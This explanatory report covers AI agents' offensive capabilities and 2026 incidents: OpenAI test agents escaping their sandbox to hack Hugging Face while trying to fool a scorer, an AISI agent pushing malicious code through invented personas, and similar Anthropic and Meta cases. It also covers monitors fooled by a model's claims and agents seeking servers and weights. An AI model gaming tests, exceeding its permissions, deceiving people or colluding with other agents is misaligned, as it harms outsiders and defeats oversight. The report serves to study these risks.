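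METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this because its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

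METR's tasks are mostly software work. For hacking alone, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a 50 percent horizon of about three hours for the best models of early 2026. The result depends heavily on how much computing the agent may use. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the 80 percent horizon of the leading models at about 2 hours with a small budget and 14 hours with one 20 times as large. (AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation.)

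### What noticing failures is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how success declines with length. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, in the way that a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every hour. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, then:

success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 4-hour horizon would complete an 8-hour task 25 percent of the time, since 2^(−8/4) is one quarter. Dividing the task into four 2-hour stages doesn't change this, because the agent would complete each stage 71 percent of the time, and 0.71^4 is still about 25 percent.

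The stages help only if something happens between them. Suppose someone checks each stage and has the agent retry it once if they notice a failure. If *p* is the chance of completing a stage on one attempt and *d* is the share of failures that the checker notices, then:

success of a stage = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If the checker notices every failure, each stage succeeds 91 percent of the time and the whole task about 70 percent. Those rates fall to 81 percent and about 43 percent if the checker notices half of the failures.

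| Share of failures noticed | Success of each stage | Success of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% |
| Half | 81% | 43% |
| All | 91% | 70% |

The checker doesn't do any of the hacking but nearly triples the success rate. Without the checker, an agent would need a time horizon almost four times as long, about 15 hours, to do as well. At METR's latest doubling rate, models would take about seven months to reach that horizon. A checker who noticed half the failures would add the equivalent of less than three months of progress.

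The 4-hour horizon is now low for software tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete the 8-hour task 87 percent of the time without any checks, so a checker would add little. A checker would still help with longer operations, because the same arithmetic applies to any task twice as long as the horizon. The agent would complete an 80-hour operation 25 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time with perfect checks.

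### Where the model breaks down

The example assumes that failures are independent, so a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. This can be far from true. In METR's results for tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one retry after each failure would raise its overall success rate from 50 to 58 percent. With independent failures, the rate would rise to 75 percent. The formula also leaves out that an operator could suggest another approach, which could work better than a retry.

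It also assumes that the checker never rejects good work. If the checker caught every failure but also rejected a tenth of the good work, which the agent then had to redo, success in the example would fall from 70 to about 64 percent.

The assumption that errors are recoverable may be the least realistic one for an attack. An agent that sets off an alarm may lose its access, and deleted data may be gone for good. Errors don't have these consequences in AISI's ranges, so the ranges probably make retrying look more useful than it would be in a defended network.

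The chance of failure doesn't seem to be the same at every step either. If a model completes The Last Ones in 65 percent of runs and averages 28.5 steps across all runs, its unsuccessful runs must end around step 22 on average. If the risk were the same at every step, they would end around step 14. The later steps are probably harder or longer, or the agents ran out of budget.

Ord's formula also disagrees with some of METR's measurements. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave that model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. A constant risk of failure would put the 80 percent horizon at about an hour and a half. METR fits a different curve, whose formula appears in a note by METR (2026). It can be rearranged as:

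success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *β* controls how quickly success declines with length. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a *β* of about 0.58, which gives a 40 percent chance of completing a task twice as long as the horizon, compared with 25 percent in Ord's model. (METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.)

The time a task takes a human may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Ord's model is therefore better for showing how checks affect a long task than for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

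### Whether an agent could do the checking

None of these tests directly measures *d*, the share of its own failures that an agent notices, but they suggest that *d* depends mostly on the feedback the agent gets.

AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can run its code or try an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. On a health benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI noted that older models gained little from extra budget because they struggled to keep track of their situation and recover from failures.

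When Kettle's agents decided for themselves whether an attack had worked, they repeatedly mistook a server's normal behavior for success, and better prompts didn't fix this. Kettle then replaced their judgment with a test run by ordinary code. At first the agents found ways around the test, such as supplying evidence that would pass whether or not the attack had worked. Kettle closed those loopholes and eventually reduced false positives to zero. This meant that no person had to review each result, though an expert who understood the agents' mistake had to design the test.

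An agent could write its own tests, but Kettle's agents would probably have written bad ones because they misunderstood what a successful attack looked like. A second copy of the same model might share the misunderstanding. As with retries, checks help much less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Models are weaker still at judging work that has no clear test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves hacking, but judging the worth of a stolen document is probably similar.

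An agent's ability to check itself therefore varies between stages of an attack. It would notice nearly every failed login, but Claude's fabricated findings in 2025 and JadePuffer's lost key produced no error message. If the agent in the four-stage example noticed every failure in the first three stages and none in the last, it would succeed 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if a person checked the last stage.

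## The OpenAI test models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, AI agents escaped the practice environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test. No person directed the attack or wanted it, so nobody had the role that the spies had in 2025 or that JadePuffer's operator had in June.

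The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026). An agent passes a task by using the flaw to retrieve a flag, as in hacking competitions. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide an outside check on the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they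 couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Warning signs from May

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they used a shared software package server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They moved between systems by exploiting flaws in shared infrastructure and using credentials that people had left exposed online.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent stuck on a spreadsheet task tries to break into the package server to get online, and fails |
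| May 12 | Another agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents get online through the server; around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the server; an alert reaches OpenAI staff, who let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | The agents' traffic crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
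| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and get online again |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–21 | Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster; OpenAI stops the tests, connects them to the intrusion and discloses its role |

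OpenAI therefore had several chances to prevent the attack. The staff who investigated the June alert traced it to agents using a message board, but advised that the test didn't have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the new board in July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 reconstructed actions between July 9 and 13. The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first server, they had administrator access to several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content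 they reached was five datasets that seem to be related to the benchmark.

Agents also read 956 of OpenAI's own secrets (stored passwords and keys) on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't know which model the system used. It reported the incident to law enforcement and suggested that the attacker might be using an unrestricted or jailbroken model. All the evidence it had at that point was consistent with a criminal using a good scaffold, because the evidence that nobody had ordered the attack was on OpenAI's computers.

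### A harmless goal and a mistaken belief

The agents' assigned goal was to pass the test, which was probably impossible for some of them because the flaw they had to use couldn't produce the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 (198 ÷ 0.93 − 198 ≈ 15). Agents with a solvable task mostly didn't need the board.

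Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check this.

The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, and others learned to fake entries in the record of their own actions. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead found that, of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions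 or records of other attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these motives, and the investigators had little time to check them. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The mistake that led to it, like JadePuffer's lost key, produced no error message. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether the answer had passed. Some agents left small programs running to report on the scorer after they stopped. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but apparently none revealed a result. Anyone who knew how OpenAI scored the test could have corrected the mistake in one message. A human operator who cared only about the score would probably have called off the attack before it began.

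People had set the agents' ultimate purpose, which was harmless. The agents chose the target and the steps, and those choices caused the harm. An agent can do serious damage without developing a malicious purpose of its own if it keeps pursuing an ordinary assignment after the permitted methods have failed.

### What people supplied

OpenAI supplied the task, the computers and the time. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and some ran for days. It also allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. The more reasoning an agent was allowed, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

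OpenAI had also lowered the safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It switched off its usual filters and left out the instructions to stay within bounds that it gives its commercial models. The monitors that read some of its other models' reasoning weren't running during this test. But neither model was one that developers train to comply with every request, so an agent's training might still have made it refuse.

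Some of the human contribution came earlier, in training. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training task, the agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this type of cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

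Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under American computer crime law, and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris wrote a program designed to spread and released it himself, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote an attack on Hugging Face or chose it as a target. The two cases are more alike in their carelessness, since in both, people started something on a network and didn't keep it under control.

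In the 2025 espionage campaign, activity mostly stopped when the operators went home. The OpenAI agents' busiest day was a Saturday. They could continue without anyone approving the next step, as long as nobody stopped them.

### What the agents supplied

The agents decided to look for help outside the test and made the plan. One of them set up the message board to ask about a flaw that seemed useless. When its allotted computing began to run low, it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and much more computing left. The new agent divided the work of fooling the scorer among hundreds of others and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

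The models also found their own infrastructure. They took over a sandbox that someone was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a stranger's account on another service and passed information through public pages on Hugging Face itself. They paid for none of this, because other people were paying for it or had put it online for free.

Setbacks seldom stopped the agents for long. OpenAI's rebuild in early July erased their first message board, but within two days they had set up another by a different method. When Hugging Face rejected their traffic as coming from bots, they looked for other routes. They reproduced one another's results and quickly disproved a wrong prediction about when their machines would restart. They were worse at understanding what people were doing. When Hugging Face finally locked them out, one agent thought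 the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

The agents coordinated poorly at times, overwriting each other's files and ignoring requests to pause. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. Some experiments were likely to ruin the test chances of any agent that ran them, so they depended on volunteers. These were usually agents with little compute left, and other agents sometimes pressed them to keep their promises.

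The agents also did some of the persuading that human operators do when they misuse AI. One agent objected to running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent, which had no more right to authorize the attack than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

Other agents did refuse. OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left, and the group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after one agent vetoed it. But of 533 agents on the board around the time the attack took off, more than 90 percent joined. They weren't a fair sample of the models' behavior, since most agents that reached the board had already been looking for a way to cheat. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

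### Whether a hacking test gave permission

On one reading, the incident is weak evidence about AI acting alone, because OpenAI told its agents to hack and switched off the filters that would have stopped them. The setup clearly mattered. OpenAI later measured how often models attack infrastructure outside their assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers use.

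A drop that large still might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that took part, seven would have remained. A single agent found both the leaked Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so seven might have been enough to begin an intrusion. But many agents joined because others were already making progress, so a much smaller group might never have got that far.

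The claim that the task permitted the attack is harder to defend. The instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw against one target, and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. The agents understood this, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agents that believed the attack was an intended part of the task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

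Agents had also broken rules during training tasks unrelated to hacking. The agent that tried to break into the package server on May 8 was trying to get some linked files for a spreadsheet. Another used a stranger's leaked Hugging Face credential to search for a protein database. A third had to make a social media post show a particular time, found no button for this, and gave itself full control of its machine to change the time. None of these tasks led to anything on the scale of July, so the hacking test may well explain why the agents went so far, but not why they went outside their assignment at all. Agents in a British test in July did something similar.

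The incident is better evidence of propensity than any case of misuse, because nobody asked for the behavior. But it is evidence about only two models, which were under pressure from impossible tasks and had few safeguards. OpenAI calls this combination rare and unexpected, although its staff had been seeing parts of it since May.

### Whether the agents wanted more than a score

The incident supports the view that agents can now replace a human operator in choosing targets, planning, coordinating and recovering from technical failures. OpenAI comes close to a broader claim, that agents can replace nearly everything an operator adds, when it warns organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It is less clear that the agents had a purpose that could have kept them going after the test.

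Many agents did things that the pursuit of their own scores can't explain. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Of the 100 agents whose motives GPT-5.6 Sol classified, 66 showed interest in getting credentials or infrastructure for the group to share, and 21 showed interest in helping other agents. OpenAI says some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information because these might help the group.

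Access is useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that collects it doesn't necessarily have a larger plan. By July 12, the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's databases, private network and internal messaging service, which they could have used to cause enormous disruption. Instead they kept searching for links to the benchmark, and the agent that had been coordinating the work on the scorer seemed to lose interest when they found none. Another agent held a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but it continued the intrusion.

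The agents' deception also fits a narrow aim. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, nearly all of them small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer. The agents also worked to get around automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although one disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to sell the stolen data or to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

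This suggests that the group's aim was still the test, even when individual agents neglected their part in it. But the outside investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and most of the important agents stopped running before anyone could see what they would do next.

### Running on OpenAI's computers

That sudden stop came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board shut down together, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the search had turned up little about the scorer. The remaining agents still managed to copy private code the next day.

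If OpenAI had also switched off the rest, the attack would almost certainly have ended. The agents' bases outside the company could store files, relay traffic and run commands, but nothing in OpenAI's report suggests any of them ran the model that issued those commands. The programs left on Hugging Face's servers would have kept checking for new instructions without receiving any.

To continue elsewhere, the agents would have needed either a copy of the model and enough computing power to run it, or access to another model. The research model is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unlikely to have fit in a rented sandbox. Using another model might have been easier, since the agents had stolen cloud credentials and dozens of keys to outside services. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those keys gave access to an AI service. Other experiments directly test whether agents can copy themselves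 and pay for servers.

Computing on this scale would also have been expensive. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits just to analyze what the agents had done. An independent group of agents would have had to earn or steal enough to pay for its own computing, which these agents never had to do.

However, new agents could continue their work after they stopped, as long as OpenAI kept starting more. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to regain administrator access and then moved further into OpenAI's research systems. Agents read 956 secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to avoid detection.

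Because the agents depended on OpenAI, it could switch them off, but only once it knew it needed to. It began stopping the tests on July 19, about five and a half hours after an alert and eight days after agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. It ended all use of the research model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed. There is no sign that any agent tried to prevent the shutdowns. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

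## The UK test agents that targeted a real software project

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents in a British government test also attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI, which was running the test, had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything.

To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, UK AISI ran seven models across the two, for a total of 122 runs, and asked each agent to find a flag in a simulated network. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did in such tests. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

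### The attack on the project

Most of the 19 actions trace back to one Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub for words matching the theme of its challenge and found a small project that nobody had mentioned to it. It decided that the project was part of the test and that compromising it would give it access to the simulated network. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust.

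The agent proposed a change that would add malicious code to the project, then posed as several invented people to press the maintainer into approving it. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The agent tried to discredit Demir from another account, edited its earlier posts to look harmless, and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

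AISI found out because the agent was using Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert on July 28. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

### Invented people in place of real ones

In the British test, a model posed as people to get a person's cooperation, the reverse of the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people posed as security staff to get a model's cooperation. A maintainer who hears from several apparently unconnected users is more likely to believe that a change is wanted and safe. To create that impression, a human attacker needs accomplices or the patience to write in several voices, while an agent can write in any number of voices.

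Registering the accounts was harder. GitHub suspended the agent's first two accounts immediately, and only the third stayed active. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes abandoned an attack because it couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account. The invented people also failed to persuade the maintainer after one real person had looked at the code.

The agent also invented its own cover story. It had reported a plausible bug in the project, and its notes show that it planned to offer the malicious code as the fix.

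AISI was partly responsible for the agent's persistence. Its standing instructions for the challenge included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and encouraged the agent to try other methods. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because that hadn't previously seemed necessary with safety-trained models.

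Anthropic describes an earlier case, outside a test, in which an agent also responded badly to rejection. A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, turned down the autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

### The mistake about the target

The agent had found the project by searching for words from the challenge, so the project was bound to match the challenge. The agent still counted the match as evidence that the two were connected.

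Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's follow-up study, found many more errors of this kind when they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. In 83 percent, it cited the maintainer's public profile, which mentioned AI coding tools, though many human programmers use such tools and say so. In 17 percent, it argued that a proper test would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be real. The researchers counted 15 types of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

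A person supervising the run could probably have spotted the mistake within minutes, because the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and the task did not mention it. It is less certain that pointing this out would have stopped the agent.

### Replaying the attack with better information

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced the follow-up study in October. During long tasks, the record of an agent's work can grow too long for the model to take in, so software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

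They first removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some undermined the agent's evidence, for example by describing the project's link to the challenge as a coincidence of names. Others stated outright that the maintainers weren't authorized targets and that the attack would affect real people. The agent then resumed work for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access.

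Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, meaning that it prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action. When the researchers instead asked it about the attack, roughly four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people.

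The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the agent to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12 percent). With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent, but it is clearly lower than before. Forbidding the attack usually worked, whereas telling the agent that it was wrong about the target had made no difference. A supervisor would therefore have needed the authority to give the agent orders or the means to switch it off.

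One weakness of the replays is that the edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent received contradictory notes. A real supervisor would presumably have removed the plan as well as corrected the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that limits on an agent's work usually appear in its main instructions, where the agent might give them more weight.

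The replays also begin with an attack already under way, so a rate of 100 percent doesn't show how readily Mythos 5 would start one. In the original test, it took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

As it went on, Mythos 5 became more confident in its excuse that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers questioned it after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, and it gave this answer increasingly often. A second model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during the replays and found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 of them, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

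### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30, five days before AISI published its report, and later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside company. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

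The worst incident involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The agent had needed an email address to publish the package. It first looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it would use to register an address. When that failed, it found a free email service.

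In July, Anthropic explained these attacks mainly as honest mistakes by models that thought they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When it edited the record to make Mythos 5's surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the surroundings were real. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognize that the results came from a real system.

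A factual correction from a supervisor might well have been enough to stop Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Stopping Mythos 5 would have required more from the supervisor, either overwhelming proof or an order.

Another AI system might have been able to supervise, depending on which one and what it was shown. Järviniemi and colleagues told several models to investigate whether the maintainer in the British case was real. Mythos 5 always answered that the maintainer was simulated, but the other models usually got it right. Anthropic's result suggests that even a copy of Mythos 5 might do better if it weren't shown the attack plan. But a checker that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the agent's excuses. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident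 because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's ordinary cyber filters, which don't depend on the model's honesty, would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July.

Meta disclosed its own case in early August. The company said in a statement that its model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that the model got online because of an error by the company testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a Google disclosure from September about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

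Incidents like these seem to be rare overall. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious as its four known incidents, which involved seven runs. This result can't be compared with AISI's 10 runs in 122, because the transcripts cover many kinds of work besides hacking and most of the agents in them probably had no way to reach an outsider.

### How newer models behaved

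AISI also tested whether models would start such an attack themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an authorized target and a history of failed attempts to break into it. They recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
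| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it couldn't see how to make the attack work. The rate rose with each new generation of OpenAI's models but fell sharply among Anthropic's after Mythos 5.

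The low rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't hold in every setting. In AISI's replays, which started with a half-finished attack, both models often continued it. In Anthropic's simulation, which had no permitted solution, they took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. They seem much less likely than Mythos 5 to start an attack on an outsider when they have other options, but neither reliably avoids attacking when those options run out or someone else has started the attack.

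AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, since Anthropic found in September that adding more safety exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. The other is that the newer models recognize when researchers are testing them. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of AISI's simulations, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. AISI can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't credit the whole improvement to training.

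A model that detects it is in a simulation may also behave worse than it would in reality, because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly labeled the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of its runs. Its 32 percent rate may therefore overstate what it would do to real people. Mythos 5 is the only model in the table that has also attacked a real outside project, so there is less reason to dismiss its simulated results.

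### How much the test conditions explain

The test conditions make the agents' conduct less surprising. AISI had set them a hacking task, connected them to the internet, removed the filters and encouraged them to keep trying. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior, but still regards the incident as serious because the agents deceived real people "without specific prompting", to an extent it hadn't expected.

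The conditions can't be the whole explanation. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unauthorized actions in a combined 44 runs. If they had shared Mythos 5's rate of 21 percent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 30,000 (0.79⁴⁴). They could easily have shared GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35, which would make the chance 28 percent. Both probabilities assume independent runs, but some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Some of the five models may also have lacked the skill to get as far as Mythos 5 did.

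Anthropic judged the British incident more harshly than its own four incidents. In September, it had noted that the agents in its own incidents never worked with other agents or tried to conceal evidence, but the agents in the British test did both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

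AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but a few reports suggest it occurs. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions an agent in Australia whose user had asked it to reserve a place in an early morning gym class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and removed another person's reservation. Schneier calls this "genie-like behavior", in which the user gets what they asked for but not in the way they expected.

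AISI concludes that its agents were trying to complete the challenge, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that agents have a propensity to harm outsiders to finish a task someone else set, but none of these incidents shows an agent pursuing a harmful purpose of its own.

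## Experiments in which AI agents seek money and servers

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those in the British test stopped when their sponsors ended the runs. Other researchers have tested whether agents could manage without a sponsor, usually by giving them one part of the problem at a time.

### What an agent would need

An agent without a sponsor still needs an account with a company that runs a model. Otherwise, it needs a copy of a model's weights and has to rent or take over a computer with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). Cloud companies and banks often check a new customer's identity, and the agent then has to keep paying its bills. It also needs another copy elsewhere, or something that restarts it, to survive the loss of a server.

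Some models' weights are harder to get than others'. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which is mainly about tiny models that train their own successors, points out that a language model can't normally read its own weights, so an agent can copy them only if it can reach the file that holds them. An agent running on Claude would have to steal that file from Anthropic or switch to an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen.

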